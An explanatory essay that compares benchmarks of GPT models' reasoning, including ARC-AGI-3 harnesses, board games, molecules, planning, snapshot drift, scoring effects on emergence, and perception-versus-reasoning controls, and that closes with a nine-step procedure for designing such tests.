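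The team behind Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, reported a score of 99.95% with a harness based on PRO-LONG, which keeps the full history in a file and lets the model look up only the parts it needs. PRO-LONG's developers found that it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, finished every level with a harness from the chipmaker Nvidia.

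Entries in the foundation's Kaggle competition were limited to far less computing power. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, which left the $700,000 grand prize unclaimed. Frieder scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics processor. His agents try a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then record in files which ideas they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The files remain available when the conversation gets too long, so they serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's compaction. He did not train the model on the test games, but he designed the whole system for this benchmark.

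### What ARC Prize does not conclude

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as a step change and as real progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, and it had said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove this. The games have a narrow format. Unlike much of real life, they have deterministic rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end.

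Practice on similar puzzles is a concern here too. The foundation's paper warns that a developer could generate many similar games and train a model on them. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about Astra's training for outsiders to judge whether the company did this.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to invent new ideas as well as discover existing rules.

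## What the eight tests share and where they differ

The table compares the eight groups of tests. Scores "rose in order" if each newer version did at least as well as the one before it.

| Test | Encoding | Chance baseline | Protection against contamination | GPT versions | Rose in order? | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChildPlay | Boards, shapes and molecules drawn in characters | 0 for molecules, 58.5% for noughts and crosses | Invented LEGO notation, unpublished molecule code | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | On four of seven tasks | GPT-4o: 55.2% overall |
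| Board games | Boards or moves in text | Chess: a rating of 400 | Invented games, random openings | GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol | No | GPT-6.1 Sol: chess rating of 1740 (GPT-6 Astra: 1996) |
| Molecules (ChemIQ) | SMILES strings | 0 to 17% | Generated questions, randomised strings | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Yes | GPT-5: 70.2% |
| Numbers | Digits grouped into tokens | Near 0 for long products | Too many products to memorise | GPT-3 to GPT-5.5 | Multiplication broadly, forecasting no | GPT-5.5: a nine-digit product right five times out of five |
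| Changed rules | Sums, maps, letter strings | Near 0 for sums, about 12% for directions | Unusual bases, invented alphabets and words | GPT-3 to GPT-5.4 | No | GPT-5.4: at least 99% best moves in disguised noughts and crosses |
| Planning | Rules in English or logic | Near 0 | Renamed actions, new problems | GPT-3 to GPT-5 | No | GPT-5: 205 of 360 problems, 152 when renamed |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Grids as lists of digits | Practically 0 | Hidden tasks, each with its own rule | GPT-3 to GPT-6.2 | Nearly | GPT-6.2: 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
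| ARC-AGI-3 | 64×64 frames as text | Close to 0 | Hidden games | GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%, or 100% with OpenAI's memory features |

ChildPlay is the only one of the eight tests that never included a reasoning model. GPT-4o, the newest model it tested, also did badly on ChemIQ, Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-1, where reasoning models later did far better. ChildPlay's conclusion that GPT models are more specialised than general therefore applies to the versions that came before reasoning models.

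"Four of seven tasks" overstates the improvement, because only GPT-4o clearly improved on the two LEGO tasks. In their revised paper, Carvalho and colleagues report best scores for LEGO validity of 50% for GPT-3.5, 51% for GPT-4 and 75% for GPT-4o, which confirms that the 95% scores in the earlier draft were wrong. For LEGO construction, the best scores are 1%, 2% and 36%. On both tasks, the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

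### Kinds of failure and what reduced them

The most basic failure is losing track of the situation, which often leads to an illegal move. In chess, GPT-3.5 Turbo's first attempt at a move was illegal about half the time, while GPT-6 Astra's was illegal about one time in 200. Reasoning training probably accounts for most of the improvement, although gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also rarely made illegal moves.

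*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) measured this failure more directly with a game adapted from a test of human working memory. A program hides tokens in boxes, and the model opens one box at a time. It loses marks for reopening a box that it should know is empty. In the hard text version, with 12 boxes, o4-mini scored 81% and GPT-5 scored 100%.

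A harness that keeps notes can help only some models here. When the harness listed the current state and all past actions on every turn, o4-mini's score on the hard text version rose to 94%. In an easy version that combined pictures with text, its score fell from 6% to 1% with the same kind of notes. Most of o4-mini's errors with pictures came from choosing boxes that did not exist, and a record of past moves is little use to a model that cannot identify the boxes. Across the eight models tested with notes, the average effect was not statistically significant.

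The models tested in ChildPlay failed at strategy, overlooking wins and blocks that were one move away. Reasoning training has almost eliminated these oversights in noughts and crosses but not in Connect Four, where GPT-5.4 lost every game to a search program. Giving the model its own search program would help, but the score would then mostly measure the program.

Models trained to reason also depend less on problems having a familiar form, as GPT-5's results on renamed planning problems show. Being able to run code helped GPT-4 with shuffled alphabets. But GPT-5.4 mini still did far worse when a less common notation replaced SMILES.

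A collapse in performance as problems get larger is harder to interpret, because a model can fail a long problem even when it has the correct method. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated planning from execution. Its prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the tester names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the total after both is −18.

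Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1%, 86% of runs would still have been free of errors, so accuracy on individual turns was falling. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Models did much better on turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct than when some were wrong. They seem to have continued a pattern of mistakes as they continue other patterns in text.

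Larger models were more accurate with a long record, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Training Qwen3 to reason before each answer removed this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and get the total right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 numbers for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

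Sinha and colleagues argue that the Apple study's models also failed at carrying out a plan, since they began the Tower of Hanoi correctly. That is plausible, but the addition task in their own study is easier in one respect, because numbers can be added in any order or in separate groups, while each disk move depends on all the moves before it. Tools and harnesses help with both tasks. Code execution removed most of the difficulty from long sums, and GPT-4.1 mini completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi with a harness that asked for one move at a time.

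The harness caused most of the memory loss between steps. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by keeping its private reasoning and summarising long histories. But Sinha and colleagues found that removing old answers helped models that did not reason, presumably because it also removed the errors in them. A model probably needs to keep its conclusions and the current state, rather than everything it wrote.

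### When a model changes but its name does not

A tester who compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 assumes that each name refers to one unchanging model. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) checked this by comparing OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of both models. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% between the two snapshots, while GPT-3.5 had become much better. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

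Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so always answering "prime" would have scored 100% and always answering "composite" would have scored zero. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the other direction.

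The written working did not show real calculation either. When asked about 19,997, the March GPT-4 listed the primes it should divide by, then wrote that none of them divided the number, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both snapshots of both models were guessing.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. On this expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% later. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the March score is hard to reconcile with pure guessing. The choice of composite numbers may explain the discrepancy, since Narayanan and Kapoor left out any with a factor below 30. Most composite numbers have such a factor, and a model may notice that a number ends in 5 even if it cannot carry out a full check.

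Part of the decline had a simpler cause. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed that the June GPT-4 often ignored the instruction to think step by step and just answered yes or no. The code-writing test had a similar problem. The June snapshot put extra text around its programs, and Chen and colleagues counted a program only if the whole reply would run unedited.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in pretraining, from its behaviour, which later training can change. The distinction is useful for chess, where chat models kept some skill that the usual prompts did not bring out. It is too strict for newer models, because reasoning training, which also comes after pretraining, has produced large gains on several of the eight tests. But a drop in performance between two snapshots is weak evidence of lost ability until someone has tried other prompts, settings and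 harnesses.

### All-or-nothing scores

Most of these tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. This can turn a steady improvement into a sudden one. As in long multiplication, a model that gets each step right with probability p, with independent errors, completes n steps with probability

pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
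|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 693 steps |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99 improves by nine percentage points on single steps and by 55 on ten-step problems. Someone who saw only the ten-step result might think the model had acquired a new ability.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring method was behind many reports of emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. They scored the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions in two ways. When only exact answers counted, accuracy rose sharply in the largest models. When they counted wrong tokens instead, the same answers showed smooth improvement with model size.

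They also gave the models more problems and found that the small ones scored above zero, but too low for a short test to detect. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two measures, exact match or multiple choice. Carvalho and colleagues cite this work in the ChildPlay paper.

Partial credit is not always the better measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, questions whether counting wrong tokens is a suitable test of arithmetic. If the right answer is 10,414, both 10,314 and 90,414 have one wrong digit, but only the first is close. Partial credit also has a chance baseline. In the small ARC puzzle with the grey bars, a solver that returned the test grid unchanged would get eight of the 12 cells right without understanding anything.

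The choice of measure does not explain every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two collections of multiple-choice exam questions to test models at points during their training. It measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. The scores still stayed flat until the model's error at predicting text dropped below a certain level, and then began to improve. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

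Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to make a different point. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s gives the length of task a model can manage:

n = ln s / ln p

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 0.99 to 0.999 lets it manage tasks ten times as long, even though a one-step test would show only a small gain and seem saturated. The single-step score is therefore better for judging whether a skill appeared suddenly, and the all-or-nothing score is better for judging whether the model is reliable on long tasks.

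### Do higher scores mean greater general ability?

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that rising benchmark scores are not a reliable sign of general ability. Fodor's first reason is that developers optimise models for the benchmarks. Even without contamination, a model can learn patterns in a public test's questions. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a poorer predictor of performance on other tasks.

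Fodor's second reason is that benchmark designers, in his view, too often assume that a task which demands insight from people will demand it from a language model too. People need intelligence to play chess, but a chess program plays well without being intelligent in any general sense. Few designers check whether high scores go with good performance on practical work.

The third reason is that scores drop when testers change the questions. GPT-4 got 65% of one benchmark's public physics questions right, but only 26% of newly generated ones. In another study that Fodor cites, changing the names and numbers in school maths problems lowered models' scores by between one and nine percentage points. Adding an irrelevant statement lowered scores by as much as 65 points, and lowered o1-preview's by 17.

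Fodor's most instructive example is BERT, an older language model. Researchers trained it on logic puzzles produced by one program, and it solved new puzzles from that program almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on harder puzzles from a second program, which sampled the same set of possible puzzles differently. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first program's output instead of the logic.

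These examples make a strong case against trusting public tests of the GPT-4 generation, though the physics comparison assumes that the new questions were as easy as the old ones. Fodor's case against reasoning models is weaker. He expected them to imitate reasoning steps from their training data without learning a problem's structure, and he noted that the models were too new for anyone to have published a significant evaluation. GPT-5 has since found paths through newly listed molecules and solved planning problems with meaningless names, and GPT-6 Astra has won games that OpenAI could not have seen. Memorising answers to public questions cannot explain those results, although practice on similar puzzles may have helped.

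Some researchers see evidence of general ability in the way scores on different tests rise together. Haznitrama and colleagues examined the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding, long documents and tool use. They found a single factor using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many measurements.

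Each benchmark has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The highest loading was 0.94, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the lowest was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that benchmark's scores that the factor accounts for. This share is 89% for GPQA Diamond, 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, and 75% on average across all ten benchmarks.

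This counts against the idea that each high score comes from separate preparation for one test. But the 156 models differ greatly in overall strength. If a school gave ten tests to pupils aged five to 15, it would also find one strong factor, which would mostly be age. For language models, that factor could be the amount of computation and data used to train each one. Developers could also have prepared their models for all ten benchmarks at once, since the benchmarks are well known.

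Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are partly redundant. None of the ten was a board game or a spatial puzzle, so the factor may not extend to such tasks. The models' scores on pattern puzzles shown as pictures barely correlated with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated strongly with their scores on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87). The second figure comes from only six models, so it is only weak evidence that visual puzzles measure something else.

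The factor analysis is therefore a weak reply to Fodor. It can help predict which of two models will do better on a new test, but not whether either will do well. Results on hidden or newly generated problems are better evidence of generalisation, but they do not answer his objection about practical relevance, because scores on the eight tests have not been shown to predict useful work.

### Separating perception from reasoning

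When a model fails a spatial puzzle, it may have misread the board or reasoned badly about it. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) introduced SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tasks based mostly on tests that psychologists use with people and animals. All but one of the tasks have both image and text versions. The text versions show the same kind of scene as a grid of characters. The designers chose the characters so that every tested model would read each cell as a separate token.

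On the ten smaller tasks, GPT-4o averaged 40.1% with images and 65.2% with text, where chance was about 23%. This gap exaggerates the effect of using text instead of images, because one task had no text version and the text versions of three others were substantially easier. For example, the image version of mental rotation uses three-dimensional shapes, while the text version uses flat ones and a limited set of rotations.

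The benchmark's control questions are more informative. They test whether the model can read the input, for example by asking how many objects there are or whether one is to the left of another. The table compares GPT-4o's average score on these questions with its score on the task itself, in percent. Random guessing on the tasks would score 25%.

| Task | Input | Control questions | Task | People on the task |
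|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find target symbols in a grid | Image | 77 | 70 | 95 |
| | Text | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Imagine the view from another position | Image | 92 | 27 | 80 |
| | Text | 97 | 56 | 75 |
| Estimate a direction after following a route on a map | Image | 80 | 30 | 83 |
| | Text | 91 | 29 | 67 |

In the symbol search test, GPT-4o had trouble reading the images but did almost perfectly when given text, so its main problem was probably perception. In the test of imagining another viewpoint, it could say where the objects were in the picture but did no better than chance when it had to imagine being among them. Text improved its score on this test too, but the score remained well below that of humans.

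Changing the encoding made no difference to performance on the route task, which suggests that the model failed after reading the map. The problem could be memory rather than spatial reasoning, because the control questions were about a single view, while the task required combining between 13 and 72 views. People found the text maps harder than the pictures, so comparing models with humans on a text version can be unfair to the humans.

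GPT-4o was also the strongest model in ChildPlay. It read SPACE's text grids almost perfectly, which suggests that it could also read simple boards of characters, at least when each cell was a separate token. Molecules drawn in characters are less regular, and nobody asked it control questions about them.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that the gap between text and images persisted in GPT-5. The model scored 100% with text and 63% with images alone on the hard version of the box game. Since it could keep track of the boxes when they were numbered, most of the loss must have come from working with the images.

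### How to build such a test

The faults and strengths of these studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to test the next GPT version.

1. Choose a task on which knowing the rule and remembering familiar answers lead to different responses. Addition in base 9 is a good example.

2. Generate the problems with a program and make a fresh set for each round of testing. ChemIQ and the running-total test both do this. A fixed secret set, such as ARC Prize's semi-private one, is weaker protection.

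3. State every rule that the solver needs, then check that each problem has a solution and that the scoring program accepts every correct answer. ChildPlay's prompts left out the length of a brick, and the example that Carvalho and colleagues print to illustrate the notation contains bricks that would overlap. The Apple study included river crossings that nobody could complete, and the AMD researchers' answer key rejected some winning moves.

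4. Score a few players that have no skill. One that stacked discs in a single column would have put ChildPlay's Connect Four results in perspective, and one that always answered "prime" would have exposed the flaw in the first prime-number test.

5. Add control questions, and present the same problems in a second encoding. SPACE's questions showed which failures began with reading the input. GPT-5 did better on molecules when it received a list of atoms and bonds, so part of its difficulty had been the SMILES notation.

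6. Increase the size of the problems gradually, and record the first error as well as the final result. In the Tower of Hanoi, the position of the first wrong move revealed that models made errors more often on larger puzzles, which the all-or-nothing score could not show.

7. Fix the snapshot, reasoning effort and harness, and save the complete replies. Where possible, run each version both in a common harness and with its developer's own memory features, as ARC Prize now does. Once OpenAI retires a version, saved replies may be all that later researchers have.

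8. Report every run with its margin of error instead of choosing the best. ChildPlay's summary used each model's best temperature, which hid large swings in GPT-4o mini's results at noughts and crosses.

9. Give people the same problems under the same conditions. The PlanBench researchers gave no human scores for Mystery Blocksworld, so nobody can tell how much of GPT-4's drop came from strange words making the rules harder for anyone to follow.
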